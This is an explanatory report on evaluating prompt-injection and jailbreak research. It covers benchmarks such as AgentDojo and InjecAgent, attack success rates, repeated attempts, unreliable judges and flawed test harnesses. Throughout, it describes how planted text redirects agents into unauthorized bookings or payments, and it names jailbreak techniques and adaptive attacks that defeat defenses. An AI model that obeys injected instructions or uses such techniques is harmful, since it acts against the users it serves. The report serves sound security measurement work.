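# How to judge empirical claims in AI agent security preprints

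## What agent security papers claim and how they reach readers

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, chooses tool calls and acts on their results. The tools are ordinary software, such as an email client, a calendar or a payment function. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. The model writes a tool call with its arguments, and the surrounding software executes it. The software then adds the result to the same text that contains the instructions, and the model reads all of it before choosing the next call.

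Developers put markers between instructions and retrieved data, but the model processes everything as one sequence, and nothing forces it to give the user's request priority over a sentence in a stranger's email. Anyone who can write into a page or message that the agent will read can therefore try to redirect its actions by planting instructions there, which is called indirect prompt injection.

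*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives a mild example of an attack. A user asks an agent whether a dentist has good reviews, and the agent calls a tool that fetches them. One of the "reviews" is a request to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent books the appointment and fails if it only reports on the reviews.

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user gives a model to get an answer it would otherwise refuse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent-safety benchmarks, treats direct misuse by users and indirect injection as separate risks. The distinction matters because in an injection the user is the victim, and the injected act may be ordinary. An agent should book an appointment when its user asks, for example, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does not by itself protect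 it from an injected instruction to book one.

Some papers also cover direct prompt injection, where the malicious text is in the user's own prompt. Success rates can differ a lot between direct and indirect injection. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found average success rates of 73% for direct and 28% for indirect injection across the same thirteen models.

### What the papers measure

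Agent security papers often report three measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which an attack counts as successful. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it, and utility under attack is the share it completes during an attack.

A low ASR means little without the other two metrics, since an agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested an injection detector on τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks. ASR fell from 56% to zero, but benign utility fell from 52% to 7%. Weak models can also look safe, because they often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when they try.

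Three benchmarks supply many of the figures in this literature.

*AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), tests agents in a simulated environment where they do tasks for a user with email, Slack, travel bookings and a bank account. An attacker controls some of the text the agent reads and tries to make it do a different task, such as transferring money to the attacker's account. Code checks the agent's output and the state of the environment, and scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately.

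Agent Security Bench tests agents on tasks in ten roles, including system administrator and e-commerce manager. The attacker adds a tool to the agent's toolkit and tries to get the agent to use it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent uses that tool. Utility depends on whether the agent calls all the tools that the user's task requires.

InjecAgent gives the agent a prewritten tool response that contains the injected instruction. The attacker wants either to cause direct harm, such as a payment or an unlocked door, or to obtain the user's private data. InjecAgent scores whether the agent makes the harmful tool calls, not whether it completes the user's task.

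A benchmark's case count can make its tests seem more varied than they are. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, so its original 629 cases come from 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. InjecAgent gets its 1,054 cases by pairing each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions.

### One claim taken apart

A typical claim in an agent security paper is "this defense cuts ASR on AgentDojo from 58% to 0% with GPT-4o." Nearly every word reflects a choice that the claim doesn't explain. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report this result for their Sanitizer, which passes every tool result through a language model that rewrites it without suspected injections before it reaches the agent. In their table, ASR is 57.69% without the defense and 0.00% with it.

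The name "GPT-4o" has covered several versions of the model. Debenedetti and colleagues give an identifier dated May 2024 in their example code. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) lists exact identifiers, access dates and sample counts for thirteen models. Without such details, nobody can know which version to retest. A result for a 2024 model is also weak evidence about the models people deploy in late 2026.

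"On AgentDojo" is also imprecise. The benchmark had 629 cases in 2024, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe 949, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) mentions more than 900. The harness, the software that sets up the cases, runs the agent and scores the result, can also differ. With no attack and no defense, GPT-4o completes 69% of user tasks in the original paper and 83% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' table. The model version, the harness, the task set or the method of averaging could each explain the gap, and readers can't tell which from a claim that names only the model and the benchmark.

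The sentence doesn't mention the attacker, who probably matters most. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings of the same injections on GPT-4o. Three succeeded in 4% to 6% of cases, and the fourth, which became the standard attack, succeeded in about half. Just addressing the model by the wrong name cut the success rate from 46% to 24%. The 0% in the claim was measured against that standard attack, which is static, meaning that its text is fixed and was written without regard to the Sanitizer. The claim should also give the number of attempts, because an attacker who may try many wordings on each case needs only one of them to work.

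The judge is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. AgentDojo uses code as its judge, partly because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack a language model acting as judge. The same Sanitizer leaves an attack success rate of 16% on Agent Security Bench. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute this to the scoring rule, which counts any call to an attacker's tool as a success, even when the tool does something harmless.

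Sample size limits how precise the percentages can be. With 629 cases, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Zero successes in 949 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, and the actual trials are not independent because they reuse the same tasks and injections.

The 58% figure shows why honest and careful reporting matters. Debenedetti and colleagues give the success rate of their standard attack on GPT-4o as 47.69% in one table and 57.7% in another. The higher figure looks like a mistake. The same table lists a combined attack that uses the best of four wordings for each case, yet it scores 57.55%, slightly less than one of those wordings alone. They also write that combining the wordings adds ten points, which fits a starting point of 47.7% but not 57.7%.

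It is unclear whether Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured their 57.69% themselves or reused an earlier result. They report their own error margin for it, but the utility under attack in the same row, 50.01%, matches a figure in the 2024 paper to the second decimal. Checking this would require the traces, the saved records of each run with every tool call. The figure dropped to zero either way, but the size of the drop depends on the answer.

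### Four kinds of claim

Security papers make claims of very different strength, often in the same abstract, and evidence that is enough to support one claim can provide almost no support for another.

The most modest claim is that an attack exists. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) made this claim about indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, and demonstrated their attacks on real systems, including Bing Chat. One well-documented run is enough to support such a claim, without a success rate, if the record shows the system, the date, the planted content and the action that followed. The demonstration still shows that the vulnerability existed, even if the vendor fixes it the next week.

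To support a claim about an attack's success rate, authors need a defined set of cases, a stated attacker, a judge that someone has checked, and a sample large enough for the precision they report. They also have to state the denominator. Zhan and colleagues exclude malformed outputs from their main figure and report the rate over all outputs separately. If half of an agent's 1,054 outputs are malformed and 100 attacks succeed, the rate is 19% with malformed outputs excluded and 9.5% with them included. The mix of cases also affects the rate. Debenedetti and colleagues' standard attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases but never succeeded on one injection task in the travel suite, which required two unrelated malicious actions. An overall rate is an average over the cases the benchmark's designers included, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a deployed agent will fall for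 an attack.

A claim that one method beats another needs the same evidence as a claim about a single rate, but for both methods and under the same conditions: one model version, one harness, one set of cases, one attacker, and equal effort in tuning each method. This is rarer than readers might expect. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of several rival defenses, so they printed the published figures and marked them as such. They were candid about this, but the comparison is then between results from different papers. Their figures for another defense, which repeats the user's prompt after each tool call, match those in the 2024 AgentDojo paper to the second decimal, so they probably come from the older, smaller set of cases.

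Model rankings also agree poorly across benchmarks. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and measured how far the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical order). They got 0.10, no better than chance. Some disagreement was to be expected because the four benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, but the result still undermines an unqualified claim that "model A is safer than model B".

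The claim that a defense is robust is the hardest to support, because it covers attacks nobody has tried yet. Stopping a fixed list of attacks is little evidence of robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues write that it is "extremely easy" to build a fragile defense that stops any specific attack. The minimum evidence is a test with an adaptive attack, one that people who seriously want to break the defense have revised based on how it works. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their own defense this way. On AgentDojo's Slack suite, they escalated from the benchmark's existing attacks to disguised injections, and then to a language model that rewrote failed attempts with knowledge of the defense. The attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from 0% to 30%. The 0% can be a correct rate for the attacks tested, but only the 30% is much evidence about robustness.

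### Three ways of checking

Researchers use the terms "reproduction," "replication" and "retest" loosely, and other fields define them differently. In this report, a reproduction repeats a study under its original settings to see whether it gets the same numbers. A replication tests the same claim with a new implementation or new data. A retest tests a published claim under harder or corrected conditions.

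For the Sanitizer, a reproduction would run the original code with the same GPT-4o version on the same 949 cases and check whether the result is again 0%. This can catch mistakes and missing settings, and it need not be expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that their full attack suite cost about US$35 to run on GPT-4o, and they released all model outputs. But if the judge is wrong, an exact reproduction will give the same wrong number. A replication might use a new sanitizer written from the paper's description, or test the idea on a different set of tasks, to learn whether the effect comes from the idea or from one piece of software. The 30% came from a retest. The original 0% is still valid as a measurement, but the retest changes what a reader should conclude from it. A failed reproduction is much more damaging to a paper, though the cause may simply be that the vendor has withdrawn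 the model version.

### From arXiv to the reader

Most of these papers appear first on arXiv, a free server for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Volunteers moderate submissions, but arXiv writes on its *Volunteer Moderators* page that they "are not referees" and that a typical day involves ten papers in about ten minutes. In a minute, a moderator can see whether a paper is in the right category and looks like research, but no one at this stage runs the code or looks at a trace. Moderation is closer to "career review", a phrase Data & Society quotes, meaning a check on whether the author seems to know the field.

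arXiv receives too many papers to check each one in depth. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. arXiv has limited each author to two new submissions a month since 1 October, but it still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). arXiv now relies on outside peer review for survey and position papers in computer science because it lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks, The Decoder reports. Ordinary research papers, including those that present a new attack or defense, only have to pass moderation.

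Researchers in many disciplines browse arXiv as part of their working day, as Scientific American describes. Alignment researchers, who study how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, have particular reasons to read papers before peer review. They need to know whether an agent can safely handle untrusted text while people are deciding what to let it do, and review is slow compared with those decisions. Greshake and colleagues posted their paper in February 2023, and it appeared at a peer-reviewed workshop that November. New models arrive even faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after the first version of the AgentDojo paper, and it had the highest benign utility in the revised version's table. A reader who waits for the reviewed version of a paper will often get better-checked numbers about a model that has since been replaced.

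## How the attack success rate depends on attempts and judges

Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and report very different success rates if one allows more attempts or uses a more lenient judge. Most research on this problem concerns jailbreaks, where the judge decides whether a text is harmful, but the same arithmetic applies to injections against agents.

### Counting goals instead of responses

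A test starts with n goals, such as harmful requests to get answered or unauthorized payments to trigger. The attacker gets up to K attempts at each goal, and the judge marks every response as a success (1) or a failure (0). Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual success rate as:

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K]

Here qᵢ is the i-th goal, yᵢₜ is the response to the t-th attempt at it, and J is the judge. The bracketed term equals 1 if any attempt at that goal succeeded and 0 otherwise, so the result is a share of goals. A goal achieved in one of a hundred attempts counts as much as one achieved in all of them, so the ASR at K = 100 can be 100% even if the model refused 99% of the time.

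Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, that chance is about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400, although each attempt is still only 1% likely to succeed.

The relevant success rate, 1% or 60%, depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone who can email the same assistant every day gets many, while someone whose planted text the agent will read only once gets one.

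### Where the simple formula breaks down

The formula describes a single goal, but a benchmark averages over many, and they are rarely equally hard. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on 10 of 100 goals and no chance on the other 90. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but after 90 attempts at each goal the ASR is about 10% rather than 60%, because more attempts don't help with the 90 goals that can't be achieved.

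Published results for agents flatten out in this way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections succeeded against that model in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A constant p of 4.7% would give 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July 2026 figures for newer models. The rate for GPT 5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% with one attempt to 20.0% with fifteen, where the formula gives 38%. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.2% to 2.0%. The gap is most likely due to some goals being harder than others, although attempts that resemble one another would have a similar effect.

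Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences directly. They draw each harmful request's success probability from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests for which all N attempts fail then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have probabilities close to zero. With α = 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of its previous value. With a constant p, it would fall almost to zero. The same kind of curve had been reported earlier without this explanation. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) starts from the finding that jailbreak success, averaged over many prompts, follows a power law in the number of attempts.

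Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline, though their introduction gives the first figure as 1.25. They also found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed between one attempt and fifteen, so a paper that reports results for only one number of attempts may be reporting the number at which its own attack wins.

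Repeated attempts can also be near-duplicates of one another. At temperature 0, a setting that removes deliberate randomness from the output, and with a fixed random seed, a model asked the same question a hundred times should give nearly the same answer each time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes this defect in one of its own experiments, where a hundred draws differed only because of small irregularities in how the server batched requests. The paper recommends counting the distinct responses per goal and dividing by the number of draws. A value near 1 means that the attempts differed, and in the paper's main experiments it was 0.97 to 1.00.

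Attempts also aren't independent when attackers learn from their failures, but in this case the formula may underestimate the danger, because p can rise as attackers use what they learned from each refusal in the next attempt.

### What a wrong judge does to the number

A judge can miss a real success or report one that never happened. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. The rate that ends up in the paper is then:

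observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

If an attack succeeds in 2% of responses, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, the observed rate is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. The judge classifies about 95% of all responses correctly, but nearly three quarters of the successes it reports are false because failures outnumber true successes 49 to 1.

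If the judge's two error rates are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate, but when successes are rare, a small change in the FPR changes the result a lot. If the FPR were 4% instead of 5%, the same observed 6.7% would imply a true rate of 3.1%. If it were 6%, the true rate would be 0.8%. Few papers measure their judge's error rates precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

Taking the best of K responses makes this worse, since the judge has another chance to raise a false alarm with every extra response. The table continues the example, assuming that all goals are equally hard and that the judge's errors are independent.

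| Attempts per goal | True ASR | Reported ASR | Reported ASR if no response is ever harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% | 40% |
| 50 | 64% | 97% | 92% |

At 50 attempts, a model that never produces anything harmful scores 92%, and one that usually does so at least once scores 97%, so the scores barely distinguish them. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point with a much better judge, one that wrongly flags only 1% of responses. With 50 attempts per goal, the reported ASR would be about 39.5% even if no attack succeeded. Actual errors probably cluster, because a judge that misreads one odd response will tend to misread similar ones. False successes then accumulate more slowly on some goals and faster on others. Either way, a judge's accuracy on single responses is a poor guide to its accuracy over 50 attempts.

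### One set of attacks, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. They ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 harmful requests from the widely used AdvBench collection. The methods included translation, fictional framing, persuasion and automated searches for text that weakens refusals.

Three judges then scored the results. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score and counts any score above 0.5 as a success. The third judge, a larger language model called Qwen3-30B, follows a written rubric to check whether the response refuses and, if not, how specific and convincing it is. The table pools the three models, so each figure is a share of 150 cases.

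| Method | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Low-resource languages are those with little text available for training, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Translation into them ranks best of the eight attacks by keyword matching and worst by the rubric. By the rubric it does even worse than no attack, 4 cases against 12, although it had four languages to choose from for each request. Of 50 final Vicuna responses examined, 31 just translated the request back into English, treating the prompt as a translation exercise. Keyword matching counted these as successful attacks because they contained no refusal phrase.

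The classifier counts far fewer DeepInception attacks as successful than the rubric does, but far more translation attacks, so neither judge is consistently stricter.

The number of attempts also mattered. On Vicuna, with the rubric as judge, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for DeepInception. The rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had one response. When DeepInception had five responses and the rewriting attack had a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. This change reduced the rewriting attack's starting points as well as its attempts, so the result shows that the ranking depends on the setup, but not how much of the swing comes from the number of attempts alone.

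Another experiment used no attack. The authors sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times in its original wording, at temperature 0.8, the documented default of the software they used. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% according to all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. Manual inspection suggested about 42%, which the authors call an informal observation. The paper lists a fixed seed among its settings, which would normally make repeated responses to a request identical, but the rise from 0% shows that they were not.

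Half of that 100% ASR therefore seems to come from the judge's errors, but the other half may be real successes. If each response had a 0.7% chance of being harmful, sampling 100 responses per request would produce about a 50% ASR, while a test with one response for each of 50 requests would usually find no harmful responses. The authors suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare but not impossible. They leave open whether the extra successes are instead a side effect of sampling so many odd outputs.

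The study has serious limits, most of which the authors state. They had no human reference labels, so they can show that the judges disagree but not which one is right. They did not repeat the full experiment to measure how much the results vary. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided another attack, so it was partly judging its own work, and it gave the persuasion attack a 100% success rate on Vicuna. When an attack produced several responses, the classifier judged only the one that a separate scoring model picked, while the rubric judge scored them all and kept the highest score. The authors write that their scoring and selection code still needs checking. These limits could not plausibly account for the gap between 4 and 144 successes out of 150, but smaller gaps in the table are less reliable.

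In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of selection by judging the same saved outputs twice with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark. The classifier takes as input a description of the forbidden behavior along with the response. When they gave it the full attack prompt as the description, it marked 83% to 94% of the outputs as harmful, depending on which helper model had written the attack. When they gave it the original harmful request instead, it marked 3% to 18%. A paper that says only "we used the HarmBench judge" therefore omits a choice that changed the measured success rate by more than 70 percentage points in this test.

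The choice of judge can even determine whether a defense appears to work. In the same study, a defense that adds an optimized safety prompt raised the ASR by 3.2 points according to the main judge, but lowered it by 2.0 points according to a check for refusal phrases at the start of the response. Hong and colleagues had no human labels either.

### The Scots Gaelic jailbreak

Yong and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that they could jailbreak GPT-4 by translating harmful requests into languages such as Scots Gaelic, which alone had a 43% success rate. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they also counted success over groups of languages, which is a best-of-K measure because it assumes an attacker could pick whichever language worked for each request.

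Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the 43% and found that the outputs were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They describe the attempt in more detail in a blog post, *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024). The original paper had illustrated the attack with the opening of GPT-4's answer to a request for bomb-making instructions. The team sent GPT-4 the same Scots Gaelic prompt, got a similar opening, and at first thought they had confirmed the result. Then they read the rest of the answer, which was vague advice about planning, gathering materials and testing. GPT-4 had stopped refusing, as Yong and colleagues reported, but its answer wouldn't help anyone build a bomb.

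The team suspected that jailbreaks often make models less capable as well as more willing, so they applied 37 jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions, which GPT-4o has no reason to refuse. Its accuracy was 75% without a jailbreak and fell with nearly all of them. It dropped below 15% with every variant that encoded the question in Base64, which writes data as strings of letters and digits. Hong and colleagues later saw the same effect with harmful requests. Ministral-8B, a small model with weak safeguards, gave harmful answers to 55% of plain harmful requests, but to only 25% on average across 16 attacks that disguised them. It could not understand some of the disguised requests, so it looked safer than it was.

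### Judges against human labels

Souly and colleagues built the rubric that Nguyen and colleagues later borrowed, and compared it with human ratings. Five people scored 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and the team converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that looks for refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). The rubric, applied by GPT-4o-mini, overestimated harm by only 0.01 and had a correlation of 0.85. The team was testing its own judge, but it also reported that a competitor, the HarmBench classifier, did almost as well, with an overestimate of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.82.

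Automated judges look much less reliable in a larger and more recent audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). It compares four of them, including HarmBench's, with 6,642 human labels on outputs from four open-weight models under five attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better than chance. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time. Agreement between judges did little to show that they were right, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

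The two results conflict less than they seem to. To save money, the later team had people review only the outputs that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept the cases that an automated judge is most likely to get wrong. The "coin flip" fairly describes performance on these hard cases, but not on everything a model writes.

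The paper gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. It also states that outputs become rarer as the harm score rises, which suggests that the counts are right. If so, people agreed with only 22% of the flags. In the worked example above, a judge that was right about 95% of all responses was right about only 27% of those it flagged, so a fairly good judge could produce a figure like 22% when there are very many failed attempts.

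A best-of-K attack creates this situation. One attack in the audit makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, with small random changes to the text. In one comparison, on the smallest model, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks before the authors corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, and multiplying the ASR by the share of flags that people confirm.

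### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when a difference between two ASRs supports a conclusion about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, just as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival in a wider group of patients. They argue that a comparison is sound if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

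In a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, a method that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89%, while GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text to add to the request, scored 31%. The first method used 49 settings with eight responses each, which gave it 392 attempts per request, while GCG had one. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time. The first score measures success in any of 392 attempts and the second measures success in a single attempt, so neither a larger sample nor a significance test would make them comparable.

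Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, with 49 responses at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at almost all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random, so most of the method's apparent power came from the repetition. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed and raised the success rate of others from practically zero to slightly above it. This barely changed the average, but it let an attacker with 49 attempts succeed on many more requests.

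This suggests comparing each jailbreak with the unmodified request, repeated as often as the attack, a baseline that many jailbreak papers lack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and sent each to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature. This got an ASR of 83%. The best jailbreak in the original comparison got 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others got less than 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures aren't directly comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. But the original study's baseline allowed only one response per request, which made every jailbreak look better than it should have.

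Some of those requests, such as asking for tips on using adult dating apps, were not harmful. The authors judge that only one of ten requests in the political category clearly broke OpenAI's rules. Answers to harmless requests raise the ASR but provide no information about safety.

A comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the same judge scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge mostly misses successes on one system and mostly raises false alarms on the other, the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The second system looks clearly worse, though the only difference is how the judge handles its writing style. They therefore want papers to report judge errors separately for each model and each attack, which few papers do.

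Their conditions are sufficient for a fair comparison but not always necessary. If an attack given one attempt succeeds more often than another given fifty, on the same requests and with a reliable judge, the mismatch strengthens the conclusion. They also exempt work that aims to find an example of a failure rather than measure a rate.

### Is refusal enough?

A judge can reasonably ignore whether an answer is useful. If a company trains a model to refuse certain requests, even a useless answer to one of them is a failure of that training. A model too weak to give useful instructions today may also have a stronger successor with the same gap in its safeguards. The human labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used this standard, marking a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not have worked.

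This justifies measuring compliance, but not by keyword matching. Vicuna was not complying when it translated requests back into English, nor was Llama 2 when it sometimes produced incoherent text. Hong and colleagues point out that checking a response's opening words can also miss harmful answers that start with a warning. Any judge, whether of refusal or harm, needs testing against human labels for the same property. If a paper measures only refusal, its headline should say, for example, that the model failed to refuse 96% of requests, which is a much weaker claim than that the attack succeeded 96% of the time.

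The same distinction applies in agent tests, between trying to follow an injected instruction and completing it. An agent that tries to send money to an attacker but gets the account number wrong has done no damage, yet its defenses have failed, and a more capable agent might have completed the payment. A developer deciding what to fix needs to know about the attempt, while a user deciding whether to connect a bank account also needs to know how often such payments succeed. Software can often check both attempts and completions more reliably than a language model can judge a text, provided its rule fits the claim, and a rule that only looks for the name of a tool may not.

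## How benchmarks and test software distort results

In an agent security test, the harness sets up a simulated environment, places the injection in it, runs the agent and scores what the agent did. Any of these steps can fail without an error message, and the harness will still print a plausible percentage.

In one case from the Slack suite of Debenedetti and colleagues' AgentDojo, the user asks the agent to summarize an article that Bob posted in a channel and send the summary to Alice. The attacker wants the agent to send Alice a link to an outside website. If the harness doesn't create the article, the agent fails the user's task for a reason unrelated to security. If the injected instruction is missing from the text the agent reads, the agent can't follow it, and the harness records a failed attack. The attack also fails if the agent replies in a format that the harness can't parse,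 because no tool runs. If any use of the message-sending tool is scored as a successful attack, an agent that sends Alice her summary and ignores the attacker counts as hijacked.

Researchers have found each of these errors in a published benchmark or harness, mostly through two audits. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent while testing their Sanitizer, and released corrected versions of the first two. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), Shaw, an independent researcher working alone, audited a benchmark that the paper doesn't name and measured how much each defect changed the results.

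### Setting up the environment

In the benchmark that Shaw audited, all scenarios shared a few emails and files and one database table. Some ordinary tasks referred to files that didn't exist, so the agent got a "file not found" error and didn't finish. The harness counted this as a false rejection, meaning a legitimate action that the defense blocked. The clearest sign of the miscounting was a high false-rejection rate for agents with no defense.

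The same defect led an earlier report to conclude wrongly that gemma4:12b, a small open-weight model, could not use tools properly. The report had measured a false-rejection rate of 100%. When Shaw gave the model ten simple tasks in an environment that contained what the tasks required, it made valid tool calls in all ten.

Excluding failures that no defense could have caused lowered the false-rejection rate across 282 ordinary runs from 10.3% to 6.7%. The correction still looks incomplete, because the metric counts every ordinary task in which the agent fails to call all the required tools. In Shaw's results, GPT-5.6-terra has a false-rejection rate of 7.7% even with no defense, so only the difference from that baseline can be attributed to a defense. When a second model had to approve each tool call, the rate was 11.5%, or two more failed tasks out of 52. Two other defenses scored 5.8%,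 and their slight improvement over no defense can only be noise.

### Placing the injection

The audited harness inserted a payload (the text containing the attacker's instruction) only if a free-text field in the scenario matched one of four fixed strings. Otherwise, it inserted nothing and gave no warning. As a result, 39 of 43 payloads never reached the agent, but all 43 cases ran and counted as attacks.

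The agent never saw the intended instructions, and the cases ran against whatever default content was in the shared environment. Shaw writes that the results described one static payload repeated dozens of times, so a paper that claimed to test 43 varied attacks had mostly tested one. The error could raise or lower the ASR, depending on how well that payload worked on each model.

Shaw's replacement harness requires an exact address for each payload, such as a particular file or database column, and stops if the address doesn't exist. It also rejects a suite if the payload is in a resource that the user's task gives the agent no reason to open. These checks matter because a scenario file can have the right format, load correctly and produce a score even though the attack it describes could never have happened.

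AgentDojo's payloads do reach the agent, but they sometimes make the user's task impossible. In one example from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the injection replaces the items and amounts on that bill. No agent can then pay the right sum, even if it resists the attack. The harness records this as a loss of utility under attack, which readers will naturally blame on the agent or its defense.

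Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved such injections so that the original data survived, and loosened some utility checks that were too strict. For GPT-4o with no defense, utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%, while the ASR hardly changed, from 34.22% to 34.32%. The flaws therefore distorted claims about how well agents keep working during an attack much more than claims about how often attacks succeed.

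The revised benchmark weakens one of the paper's own claims. In the paper's main table, the Sanitizer appears to raise GPT-4o's utility under attack from 50% to 69%. On the revised benchmark, the Sanitizer still stops almost every static attack, but GPT-4o completes 72.6% of tasks with it and 72.2% without it, so almost none of the utility gain remains.

The appendix also suggests where the main table's puzzling 57.69% baseline came from. The main table gives an error margin of 3.07 points for that baseline and 2.59 for utility under attack. For the same model on the original benchmark, the appendix lists 34.22% ± 3.07 and 60.87% ± 2.59. The averages differ, but both margins match to the second decimal. The most likely explanation is that the main table combines averages from the 2024 AgentDojo paper with margins from the new runs. The table and the appendix list different variants of the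 attack, but a different attack would be unlikely to produce identical margins. If this is right, the Sanitizer's measured improvement was from 34% to 0%, not from 58% to 0%.

### Running the agent

Agent Security Bench divides each user request into two sub-tasks, and the agent picks a set of tools for each. The harness then adds the attacker's tool to both sets, whether or not the agent picked it, and counts any call to that tool as a successful attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that an injection should succeed by persuading the agent, not because the harness overrode its choice of tools. When they let the agent choose freely from the full list, which still included the attackers' tools, the attack success rate for GPT-4o fell from 73.58% to 9.25%.

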